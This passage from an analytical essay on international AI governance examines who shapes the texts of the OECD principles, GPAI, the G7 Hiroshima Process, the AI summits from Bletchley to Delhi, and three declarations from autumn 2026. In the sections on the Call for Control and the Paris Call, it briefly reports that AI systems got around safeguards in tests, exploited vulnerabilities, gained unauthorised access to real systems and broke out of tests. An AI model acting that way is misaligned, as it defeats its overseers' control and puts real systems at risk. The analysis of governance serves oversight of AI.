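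Side payments could change the result too. With three members deciding by consensus, moving the text from 3 to 6 would bring it 3 points closer to what the host wants and 3 points further from what the newcomer wants. Compensation makes sense for the host only if it can offer something worth more to the newcomer than it costs the host to provide, such as training or computing time. A funding announcement on the day of a summit may be part of such a deal, or it may have been planned for years.

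The last assumption is that the host does not value a long list of signatories. Taken literally, this would let it publish a text at 9 and sign it alone, so the result of 6 requires a host that needs one partner and gains nothing from a second. Real hosts like long lists. This host would accept 3 instead of 6 for one more signature only if it valued that signature at more than the 3 points it would lose. A very long list of signatories may therefore be a sign that the host weakened its text to get them.

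### Predictions to check against real drafts

Any test needs at least two drafts and some evidence of what governments wanted before the talks began. Two readers, working separately and without knowing which draft they have, could place each commitment on the scale. Evidence of governments' aims should come from speeches and strategies from before the first draft, because negotiators exaggerate once bargaining starts.

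The simple model predicts that if the same governments attend a series of summits, a moderate change in the host's aims should not affect the text much. In the two-member example, a host that wants 7 gets the same text as a host that wants 9, because the other member sets the limit of 6. But Velasco and colleagues found that each AI summit's main focus has largely followed the host's national priorities. This counts against the model, at least as an account of topics, and suggests that hosts have the most power over the choice of subject, as Tallberg, like Bachrach and Baratz, would expect.

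Comparing drafts can also show the effect of a veto. When a more sceptical state joins a forum that requires its consent, later drafts should move towards the status quo. If the state is free not to sign, the drafts should not move, and the states that refuse should be those whose positions are furthest from the text. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025, but only the earlier drafts could show whether France had already made concessions to them.

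A chair's influence is harder to isolate. The Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) marks which provisions the chair drafted with the secretariat's help and which the negotiators had provisionally agreed, so one could check what proportion of the chair's provisions survived into the final treaty. A high proportion might only mean that the chair was good at guessing what others would accept. The evidence of power would be stronger if the surviving provisions were also closer than the earlier text to the positions of Switzerland, the chair's country.

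Romer and Rosenthal's most distinctive prediction, that a worse fallback helps the proposer, is the hardest to test on AI forums. In Oregon, a formula based on each school district's spending in 1916 set the fallback, so current voters and officials had no control over it. Romer and Rosenthal could predict that, other things being equal, districts with a low 1916 base would later spend more. AI forums rarely offer such a clean comparison. If a serious AI accident made the lack of an agreement look worse, as if the status quo had moved from 2 to 1, the host in the two-member example could get 7 instead of 6. But the accident might also change what the other member wants, and a shift from 4 to 4.5 would by itself produce the same result.

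## Forums that set principles: the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7 Hiroshima Process

The OECD has published the names of the people who prepared its 2019 AI principles, so readers can compare the states that helped write them with the states that later endorsed them. The comparison also matters for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) and the G7's Hiroshima Process, because both build on those principles.

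### Who wrote the OECD principles and who endorsed them

In May 2018 a committee of officials from OECD member governments, now called the Digital Policy Committee, decided to set up an expert group as a step towards drafting a Recommendation the next year. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. According to the OECD, the committee then developed a draft from the group's final paper and approved it at a special meeting in March, and the Council adopted the text in May. Member governments therefore decided that there would be a text, and they controlled its final drafting and adoption.

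Outsiders had their best chance in the expert group. The OECD's list of participants names 55 members. Thirty-one belonged to the delegations of 23 countries, and two came from the European Commission. Nine represented business (four members), trade unions, civil society and technical bodies. The other 13 were individual invitees, including staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, MIT and UNESCO. Twenty of the 23 countries were OECD members, and the other three were Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Mexico had the only Latin American delegation, and no African government had one.

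Six non-member states joined the OECD's 36 members in supporting the principles from the start. AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists them as Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. None of the six had a delegation in the expert group, and the three non-member governments that did were not among the first adherents.

China was also absent, and Flood (2019), in *OECD leads push for international ethics of AI standards*, described it as refusing to take part. Yet a month later, at the G20 summit in Osaka, China welcomed the G20's version of the text, as did five other states that had not adhered to the OECD Recommendation: India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Japan, which hosted the summit, had two experts in the OECD group. By the end of June 2019, 48 states had endorsed either the OECD principles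 or the G20 version.

| States | Number | Delegation in the expert group | Vote in the OECD Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD members with a delegation | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Other OECD members | 16 | No | Yes |
| First adherents from outside the OECD | 6 | No | No |
| Russia, through the G20 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Other new supporters, through the G20 | 5 | No | No |

Eleven of the 48 had neither a delegation in the group nor a vote in the Council. They include China, India, Indonesia and Brazil, which together had 41% of the world's population in 2023. Some of the eleven may still have commented on drafts, since the OECD lets some non-members take part in its committees. The G20 governments could also have insisted on changes to their own version, but they would have been amending a finished text that most of the G20's members had already adopted. A government that disliked part of the text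 had to weigh that part against having no G20 principles, as the proposer model describes.

The Council has revised the Recommendation twice, and again only OECD members had a vote. In 2023 it updated the definition of an "AI system", partly to match other international processes. Such definitions matter because legislators copy them, and the European Union's AI Act uses one that is nearly identical. In 2024 the Council added provisions on misinformation, environmental sustainability, and ways to override or shut down systems that risk causing undue harm.

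Few non-members have adhered since the launch. In a report to the Council, the OECD (2024) listed eight non-member adherents as of December 2023. Four were from the original six, since Colombia and Costa Rica had become OECD members. The other four, Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine, had adhered in the four and a half years since the launch. When the Council revised the text in May 2024, the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the European Union. The total has presumably risen to at least 48, because Saudi Arabia has since joined GPAI, which requires new members to adhere.

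### The Global Partnership on AI

GPAI, which France and Canada first proposed as an international panel on AI, began work in 2020 with 14 countries and the European Union. India and Singapore were the only founders from outside the OECD, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Unlike most intergovernmental bodies, GPAI gave people from outside government seats on its steering committee, alongside a few member states. By 2024 the governments on that committee were India, Japan, Serbia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

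The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement that was to end in December 2023, and GPAI's members failed to negotiate a new one. GPAI (2024), a concept note by the secretariat, describes how they resolved this. A working group that began with 18 members met five times and offered a choice between a secretariat outside the OECD and a joint partnership with it. GPAI's Executive Council chose the partnership in March 2024 and approved the final terms for ministers on 26 June. Ministers had until 28 June to comment, and silence counted as consent. The secretariat wrote the proposal at the members' request, but it worked at the OECD and so had a stake in the outcome.

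Ministers announced the merger in New Delhi in July 2024, with India in the chair. Business Standard carried the view that the outcome "underscores India's leadership in the global AI discourse". The terms for India and the other five members outside the OECD were better in several ways than those of most bodies attached to the OECD. The concept note promises "no distinctions or disparities between members", and GPAI decides by consensus, so India can block a new member or a report as easily as the United States can. Members receive documents three weeks before a meeting. The annual fee for countries that do not already pay into the OECD's core budget fell from €54,000 to €20,000. Countries outside the OECD have also shared the chair. India shared it with Slovakia in late 2024, Serbia was to share it in 2025, and Singapore and South Korea chaired the ministerial meeting in New Delhi in February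 2026.

GPAI's members are equal inside GPAI but not in the OECD, whose rules of procedure it follows. Its budget is part of an OECD budget that OECD members adopt, and it rests on a Recommendation that only the OECD Council can change. India was not an adherent to the Recommendation in December 2023, but it had accepted the same principles through GPAI's terms of reference, which copied them verbatim. The merger also admitted the remaining OECD countries without an application, leaving six non-OECD countries among 44 members, by the OECD's count (2024). This would have seriously reduced the six countries' influence under majority voting. It matters less under consensus because each of them can veto a text, although a veto does not help a small delegation write one.

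Critics often say that GPAI's outside experts had little real influence, and the rules since the merger lend this some support. Business, civil society, trade unions and the technical community sit in the Steering Group, where they may propose agenda items and projects, but the group takes no decisions. In the Plenary, the main working body, they are observers without a vote. Member governments nominate most of GPAI's more than 500 experts, though the secretariat can invite others. Experts who want to do a project outside the agreed programme must fund it themselves and publish it under a separate brand, after giving members three weeks to comment. Still, experts who can put an item before governments every month have more access than they would in most forums. The best test of their influence would be how many of their proposals entered the work programme, but GPAI does not publish that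 figure.

A country that wants to join GPAI must adhere to the OECD Recommendation, show that it plays an active role in responsible AI "grounded in human rights", and be able to nominate experts in the subject. It must also pay the fee and win the consent of every member. The expert condition is the hardest for the governments with most to gain from GPAI's advice. Science|Business (2024) reported that, at the time of the merger, the partners planned to seek new members "with a particular focus on low and middle-income countries". The two countries that have joined since are Malta and Saudi Arabia, which GPAI (2026) welcomed in New Delhi. Both are high-income countries. Senegal is still the only African member.

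### The Hiroshima code and its Friends Group

The G7 governments and the European Union negotiated the Hiroshima principles and code of conduct between May and the end of 2023, without other states. In May 2024, Japan launched the Friends Group, which allowed other countries that support "the spirit" of the process to take part. The group began with 49 countries and regions, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*, and its task was to help put the finished principles and code into practice.

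The group had grown to 66 members by March 2026, when it met in Tokyo. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records that 34 members attended, including Japan, which led the discussions. The meeting's voluntary action plan (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026) contains seven sets of activities, such as workshops, training courses and a study of how the code fits with national rules. The Japanese ministry leads or co-leads five of the seven. The only other governments with a leading role are Egypt, Singapore and Thailand, while Microsoft has a leading role in four sets. None of the seven would reopen the code for revision. In Thailand's workshop, for example, participants will test an OECD policy toolkit, and the organisers will collect Southeast Asian views to align them with the existing principles.

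Those governments do get some early information. At the Tokyo meeting, the OECD announced a pilot version of a new reporting framework, the questionnaire in which companies describe how they apply the code. The final version followed in late May, so members of the Friends Group knew about the revision while there was still time to comment. The original framework was developed less openly. The G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD designed the questions with experts from government, business, universities and civil society, and the G7 approved the result in December 2024.

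### What companies have reported

By 30 November 2026, the OECD's public table contained 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from about 44 organisations in 11 countries. Japan had 11 organisations, France 10, the United States 9 and Canada 5. Germany and South Korea had 2 each, and Denmark, India, Israel, Luxembourg and Romania had 1 each. About 84% of the organisations were from G7 countries, although none was from Britain or Italy. No reports came from China, Africa or Latin America.

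The G7 presidency seems to affect who reports. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the presidency and its ministers promoted a simpler version of the questionnaire. Italy, however, helped create the framework during its 2024 presidency and still has no reports. More than 50 organisations pledged in May 2026 to use the new version, according to the OECD (2026), but only about 20 of those it named had a 2026 report in the table six months later. Mistral AI, France's best-known developer, had pledged a report but had never published one.

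Anthropic and OpenAI have each reported twice, but many of the other contributors build little or no frontier AI, including the Paris transport operator RATP and a South Korean preparatory school. This mix is partly deliberate, since the new version has separate questions for companies that build models, build applications or only use them. Because of it, the number of reports is a poor measure of how closely frontier developers follow the code.

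Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) summarises the OECD's analysis of the early reports, which found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate their systems. This finding is based on what companies chose to report. The OECD publishes submissions in full without reviewing or verifying them, and companies must leave out confidential information. A regulator in Peru can read the same submissions as a regulator in Paris on the same day, which makes the Hiroshima Process unusually open in this one respect, though the developers' home governments can still ask them for more information in private.

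### The Evian summit and its follow-up

The presidency also influences what the G7 discusses. Japan's presidency in 2023 produced the code for developers, while the G7 leaders' AI statement under Canada in 2025 concentrated on helping smaller companies adopt AI. France put secure AI first among its digital priorities for 2026. The G7 (2026) ministerial declaration records that ministers meeting in Paris in May agreed to start talks on making AI risk assessments easier to compare, and to include members of the Network in them. The same declaration "commends" the revised reporting framework but only "notes" the French presidency's work on the digital sector's use of resources. In diplomatic texts, "notes" usually signals weaker support than "commends", so France could get its topic into the declaration without every member's full support.

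The G7 leaders met in Evian from 15 to 17 June. Days earlier, the US government had barred non-Americans from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company had suspended both models for all customers (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). On the last day, the leaders had lunch with the heads of about a dozen technology companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A G7 summit had held a formal session with private companies only once before, in 2011 (Kirton, 2026, *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*). Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, notes that every G7 country had a company at the lunch, and interprets this as a sign that the other members did not want to depend on the United States. India, one of five partner countries at the summit, also had a company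 there. Neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese company attended.

The leaders adopted nine statements, none of them devoted to AI. Their main written outcome on AI is one paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), which asks finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks of frontier AI with companies and financial supervisors, and asks the G7's cyber experts to share more information. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the statement, but the other two partners, Brazil and India, are not named as supporters. At his press conference, French president Emmanuel Macron said that the wider group had coordinated the summit's work "from start to finish" (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, 2026). The statement describes a smaller role for the partners, presenting the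 text as the outcome of discussion "between G7 members", with the benefit of exchanges of views with partners.

The talks about access may have mattered more. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to let selected countries or companies use advanced American models. Because the scheme would create exceptions to American restrictions, the US government would presumably decide who qualified, even if the other six governments disagreed.

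Macron also announced a platform through which democracies would set common standards for frontier AI, which he said ministers would finalise in September. G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October. The meeting produced a chair's statement on frontier AI that mentioned a high-level group of specialists as an option, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). A chair's statement needs less agreement than a joint declaration, which suggests that the members had not yet settled what the platform would be. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will largely control whether the idea returns.

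### Does cheap joining make principles open?

Supporters of principles argue that they are the most open kind of instrument because they demand little of the states that join. The World Economic Forum (2025) makes a similar case for the Hiroshima Process, describing it as a flexible route for countries that are still building AI institutions and are not ready for formal regulation. A ministry with three AI specialists, for example, can adopt principles this year and write a law later. Critics reply that these countries join after others have drafted the principles. The three forums differ enough on the five kinds of openness to test both positions.

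| | OECD principles | GPAI | Hiroshima Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Mostly OECD members, plus invited experts | Consent of every member | G7 and EU; the host invites partners |
| Agenda | Member governments | Members, with proposals from outside groups | Mainly the presidency |
| Drafting | Experts, then the committee | Secretariat, with members' approval | G7 and EU for the code; OECD for the questionnaire |
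| Information | Public texts and policy database | Papers three weeks ahead, for members and observers | Company reports open to all |
| Later joining | Standing invitation to adhere | Fee, three conditions and consensus | Friends Group, with no binding duties |

The critics are right about the drafting. No state that joined the Friends Group from outside the G7 and the EU took part in the talks on the code, and eleven early supporters of the OECD principles or their G20 version had no formal part in writing the original. But their argument is weaker when the wording is very general. Few governments would have opposed transparency or accountability in 2019, and a country can decide for itself what such a principle requires. Being absent matters more when a text contains definitions or detailed questions that others will reuse, such as the OECD's definition of an AI system and the questionnaire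 for companies.

Low cost also explains less of the Friends Group's growth than its supporters suggest. Adhering to the OECD principles costs little too, yet few outside states have done so since the launch, while the Friends Group gained 17 members in under two years. One likely reason is that the OECD expects adherents to try to implement the Recommendation, while Friends Group members choose their own activities. If so, the group is easy to join because members have to do very little, but they also get very little control. GPAI offers outsiders the most control of the three, including a veto, and has admitted only two countries since the merger.

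An early supporter can still gain influence over the text if it has a seat when the text is reopened. Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine had adhered to the OECD principles by the end of 2023, but none belongs to GPAI, so adherence alone has not given them a place where members discuss AI policy as equals. The Digital Policy Committee's next report on the Recommendation is due by May 2029, and its last one led directly to the 2024 changes. A government outside the OECD that wants different wording would do best to send its proposals to the committee's working party on AI before that report is written, because a draft will already exist when the Council meets.

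## Summits: from Bletchley to the declarations of autumn 2026

Unlike the OECD and GPAI, the AI summits have no written rules about who decides what, so each host has chosen whom to invite, what to discuss and which draft to start from. The four summits have had different hosts, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much a host can change.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | Delhi, February 2026 |
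|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | United Kingdom | South Korea and the United Kingdom | France, with India as co-chair | India |
| Invitations | Host's choice; about 150 people | Hosts' choice; leaders met online | Host's choice; over 1,000 people | Host's choice for governments; the public could register |
| Main subject | Risks of frontier AI | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Innovation, public interest and work | Development and access |
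| Companies | Joined the talks on testing | 16 made safety commitments | Announced investments | Made commitments on usage data and languages |
| Civil society | A few dozen invited bodies, including universities | A short list of invited bodies | Many guests and side events | Large public programme |
| Signatories | 28 states and the EU | 27 states and the EU | About 60, with organisations | Nearly 90, with organisations |
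| Refusals | None among the states present | China attended but did not sign | United States and United Kingdom | None among the main AI powers |

### Bletchley's two meetings

Britain announced the subject of the Bletchley summit before it published a guest list. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that the summit would try to pre-empt the risks of frontier AI, according to UN News' *World must pass ‘AI stress test’, UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit* (2023). A government that cared more about jobs or access to computing power could accept or decline the invitation, but it had no procedure for adding an item to the agenda.

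The first day was for ministers, companies and researchers. Several British politicians, including the former prime minister Liz Truss, had objected to inviting China. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak replied that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers, and China sent a vice-minister for science and technology. All 28 states present and the European Union supported the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised cooperation on identifying the risks.

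On the second day Sunak met a smaller group, which British officials called "like-minded". It consisted of ten states (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States), the European Union and ten companies or company divisions. They produced a separate statement on safety testing, under which governments would help to test the next generation of models for risks to national security and society, before and after release. The statement was not legally binding, and Britain issued it only as a chair's statement.

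Eighteen states that had supported the declaration, including China, India and Kenya, were therefore excluded from the session on testing, while start-ups such as Inflection AI and Mistral AI took part. The practical argument for this was that testing an unreleased model means handling trade secrets and sometimes information about weapons, which the companies were unlikely to discuss in front of a rival power. But it meant that China had a say in the general declaration but not in the more practical text on testing, and Chinese developers made no promise about testing.

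Groups outside government also had complaints. The British government's list of attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes critics of the industry such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, as well as the African Commission on Human and People's Rights. More than 100 organisations and individuals, many of them trade unions and digital rights groups, still signed an open letter to Sunak criticising the summit. They called it a closed-door event that neglected the people AI was already affecting and spent too much time on speculative risks. They objected mostly to the agenda, so inviting more groups would not have resolved their complaint.

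### The Seoul company commitments

The same ten states and the European Union met again in Seoul's online session for leaders, where they agreed on the statement of intent that led to the Network. The next day's ministerial meeting was larger and included China. So within six months, Bletchley's smaller session had become a regular group, although nobody had formally created one.

Seoul is best known for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made in May 2024 and four more joined later. A company that signed agreed to do the following:

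- set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without further safeguards;
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so;
- publish a safety framework covering these points before the Paris summit.

SecurityWeek's *AI Companies Make Fresh Safety Promise at Seoul Summit* described the third promise as a commitment to shut down systems if the companies could not control their most extreme risks. Google, Meta and OpenAI made this promise. So did China's Zhipu AI, although the Chinese government did not sign the ministerial statement.

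The companies set their own thresholds. The commitments suggest that they take advice from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate". A Californian developer might consult the US government about which risks are intolerable, while the Kenyan government would learn only afterwards what had been decided. The companies had only to explain "how, if at all" governments, researchers and the public took part in assessing their models.

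Britain also organised a follow-up meeting, planned for November 2024, at which developers would discuss how to put the commitments into practice, according to ITPro's *UK to host AI Safety Summit in San Francisco*. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, counted published safety policies from 12 of the signatories, whose number had grown to 20. That is a better record than many voluntary pledges have, but publishing a policy does not show that a company would stop developing a profitable model, which is much harder to check.

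### The refusals in Paris and what changed in Delhi

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. Anne Bouverot, the French president's envoy for the summit, said in French Tech Journal's *Global AI Summit Aims to Bridge Digital Divide and Promote 'AI Biodiversity'* that it aimed both to mitigate the risks and to help AI develop towards positive outcomes. The second aim got most of the attention. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in AI in France, and a group of governments, foundations and companies started a fund for AI in the public interest.

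The summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI dealt with access, market concentration, work and energy use. It commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety but only noted the voluntary commitments made there. Its signatories included China and India.

The United States and Britain, which had signed the texts from both earlier summits, refused. The US vice-president, J.D. Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government gave nearly the opposite reason, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. Many commentators suspected Britain was following the United States, but the prime minister's spokesman denied it.

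If the British and American governments meant what they said, the proposer model's single scale does not fit Paris well. Moving the text towards stronger governance might have won Britain's signature, but it would have made an American one even less likely. France could not have satisfied both by moving the text in either direction, though a much shorter text might have worked.

A year later in Delhi, both governments signed, along with China. American policy had not softened. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the summit that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI". But the declaration was easier for the United States to sign because it centred on spreading AI's benefits and described its new initiatives as voluntary. The timing suggests that relations between India and the United States also mattered. The two countries had agreed the outline of a trade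 deal earlier that month, and India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and AI, during the summit, so it would have been awkward for the United States to refuse to sign the host's declaration that same week.

The companies' promises changed along with the summits' subject. In Seoul, they agreed to thresholds for severe risk. In Delhi, American and Indian developers agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to test their models better in more languages. These commitments are useful for a country with as many languages as India, but they have little to do with whether a company should stop training a dangerous model.

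### Did the hosts change the subject?

Velasco and colleagues found that the summits' subjects matched their hosts' priorities, but this does not prove that the hosts caused the subjects to change. Something else, such as a new American president or a fall in public concern about AI, might have changed them regardless of who hosted.

Timing helps to separate the two explanations for Paris. Britain announced the San Francisco meeting in September 2024, and ITPro's article on it already lists openness, governance, workplaces and culture as subjects for Paris. Donald Trump won the US election on 5 November, so France had moved away from frontier risk before it knew who would be president. The election, together with Britain's change of government that July, better explains the refusals. If Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak had still been in office, both countries would probably have signed at a summit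 on the same subjects.

Between the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and the Seoul summit in May 2024, Britain and the United States kept the same leaders and the same general policy on AI. The main change in how the summit was run was that South Korea was now a host, and the leaders' declaration now covered innovation and inclusion as well as safety. Britain may have wanted a broader agenda anyway after the criticism of Bletchley, so the Seoul comparison is weaker evidence than the dates for Paris.

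India clearly influenced the Delhi summit as host. It had already promoted digital public services as a tool of development during its G20 presidency in 2023. But the United States would have resisted an ambitious text on frontier risk in February 2026 whoever was host, so India chose a subject it liked from a range that American policy had narrowed.

### Did wider attendance bring influence over the text?

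The number of signatories roughly tripled from Bletchley to Delhi, but evidence from Seoul suggests that the newcomers did not also gain influence over the preparation of the texts. The British government's list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), names 20 governments, including China. The ministerial statement has 27 state signatories, eight of which are not on that list: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria.

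Some of the eight may have sent comments by email or joined a session online, and the list may have gaps. Still, nearly a third of the state signatures came from governments that the hosts did not count as participants. The Netherlands, a rich country with an important chip industry, is one of the eight, so poverty alone doesn't explain their absence from the list.

India went furthest in sharing the preparation. It set up seven working groups before the Delhi summit and had other governments help chair them, which gave countries that had only been guests at earlier summits a real role in drafting. The declaration's seven headings closely follow the groups' themes, and none is about who controls the most advanced models. India had chosen the themes, so a government that joined a group could influence what went under a heading but probably not the list of headings.

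India also delayed the declaration by a day to collect more signatures. It may have accepted a weaker text to get them, or it may never have wanted a stronger one. Nobody outside the talks can tell which without seeing the successive drafts.

India is the clearest case of a developing country gaining influence. It attended Bletchley as a guest but was not in the session on testing, then co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the one in Delhi. Its priorities reached the main text when it became host. This is encouraging for middle-sized powers that can afford to host a summit, but less so for the dozens of poorer countries that will never host one.

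Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates plans to host in 2028. Neither country was in the small leaders' groups at Bletchley and Seoul. The Emirati foreign minister signed the Call for Control at its launch, but Switzerland was not among the first signatories.

### Three declarations in nine weeks

In autumn 2026, with the next summit still months away, governments issued three new texts on AI safety outside the series. Between 21 September and 23 November, Norway and Finland published an appeal, France held a one-day meeting, and Barbados and the UN held a special summit. None of the organisers published drafts, so the first row of the table follows the rule of treating the convener as the likely author.

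| | Call for Control | Paris Call | Bridgetown Call to Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely author | Norway and Finland | France | Barbados and the UN |
| Who could sign | National leaders and ministers; the European Commission also signed | Governments, companies and research groups | No list of signatories reported |
| AI powers absent | United States, China, United Kingdom, France, Japan and India at the launch | United States and China | A US diplomat and Chinese experts were due to attend |
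| Sharing incidents | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Timely sharing, by means still to be settled | The UN Secretary-General asked for openness about incidents and near misses |
| Test access | Mandatory testing, with "sufficient access" for evaluators | Developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate" | The UN Secretary-General asked for independent evaluation and help for every country |

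### The Norwegian and Finnish Call for Control

Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, launched the appeal at the start of the UN General Assembly's high-level week, when most of the leaders they wanted to reach were in New York or about to arrive. According to the text published by the President of Finland, they acted then because AI systems had recently got around the safeguards in tests, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

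It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. It asks UN members to consider creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

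That last request is more ambitious than anything in the four summit declarations, and the process behind it was also the simplest. Governments had no conference at which to negotiate. A leader could sign or not, and the text stayed open for leaders of other countries to sign. Norway and Finland could write a text close to their own ideal, as the proposer model would predict when nobody can block the proposal.

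The day after the launch, Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing from the list of names. Britain's absence was particularly odd, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming G20 presidency. Burnham may have preferred to stay uncommitted so that he could pursue a text of his own. The same could be true of Macron, who already had plans for a French initiative.

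Norway and Finland have no developer of frontier AI, and their appeal cannot make testing mandatory in California or Hangzhou. A sceptic could fairly call it a list of things that other people should do. Its defenders can point out that two days after the launch, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI told the UN that AI could threaten humanity and asked for controls, as Jamaica Gleaner's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported. The Paris Call also cites the appeal as part of its groundwork. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that the Bridgetown summit had heeded it, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, though she has an interest in presenting the appeal as a success.

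Industry leaders were divided. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead. It also notes that US president Donald Trump's September agreement with company executives relied mainly on self-regulation. The American absence is therefore easy to understand, since mandatory testing and a new international institution were the opposite of what the White House had just agreed to.

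### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

On 9 November Macron brought together around 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. Élysée staff posted the declaration at 8.35 that evening. A group of that size can hardly have written several pages of careful commitments in one day, so France must have circulated a draft beforehand. Some of the wording reads as though company lawyers had seen it.

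The clause on testing is the clearest example. The Call for Control asks for mandatory testing, but the copy published by the Government of the Netherlands commits developers to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders test its unreleased models could argue that it already complies. It could also decide for itself when a risk is large enough to warrant evaluation.

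Other parts of the Paris Call are stronger. All signatories commit to strict compliance with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation by third parties. This adds a public promise to a legal duty where national standards are strict, but very little where there are none. Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use, which the Call for Control does not mention. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers.

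The signatories see value in agreeing how to classify incidents and in sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control. The information could pass between companies, between governments, or between the two. But the text does not specify who would receive a report or how quickly. It gives a government that buys a model from abroad no right to be told about an accident involving that model.

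Critics focused on these gaps. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc pointed out that it sets no shared limits on risk. Macron defended it by saying that everyone present had made commitments on evaluation, alerts and the responsibility of developers. His defence has some merit, because a weaker promise from the firm that owns the model may be worth more than a stronger demand from a government that doesn't regulate it. No company signed the Call for Control. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the weaker Paris text, but Google and Meta did not.

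Five of the six governments on the first list (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had already signed the Call for Control, and the sixth was France. On the first day, Macron had therefore added ten companies but no new government except his own. The three governments added by the next day were the first, other than France, that had not already signed the Call.

Two weeks later, Macron said in a video message to the Bridgetown summit that 18 leaders of states and governments and 11 AI leaders had now signed the Call, and argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to its principles, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports. If the European Union adopted such a condition, Google and Meta would have to weigh their objections against losing access to a very large market. The condition would also turn a text that a few governments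 and companies prepared into a rule for many others, so it would matter more who wrote it.

Paris is also a second test of the host's influence. Macron led both the innovation summit of February 2025 and the safety meeting of November 2026, so a change of host cannot explain the change of subject. Between the two meetings, AI systems had broken out of tests, company heads had begun to warn governments in public, and the United States had briefly cut off foreigners from two leading models. The autumn's meetings also had much the same subject despite their very different organisers. Together with the earlier evidence, this suggests that wider politics has the most influence over whether safety is a main topic, and that hosts decide what else to discuss and how demanding the text will be.

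### The Bridgetown summit and its outcome

Barbados has about 280,000 people and no sizeable AI developer. Co-hosting a summit with the UN gave it a position that very few small states have had in AI diplomacy, but it had little time to use it. The local press reported the plan on 31 October (Nationnews' *Barbados to host international AI safety summit* (2026)), a little over three weeks before the meeting, although invited governments may have known earlier.

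More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, rather than the expected 150, 谭 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*. The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome, according to Global Issues, but the summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes this text as urging governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. The report names no signatories. Since governments did not negotiate the text line by line, the co-hosts most likely wrote it.

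Participants also proposed regional pools of AI processors so that every country could have a basic level of computing power. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said they urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, presumably the Norwegian and Finnish appeal.

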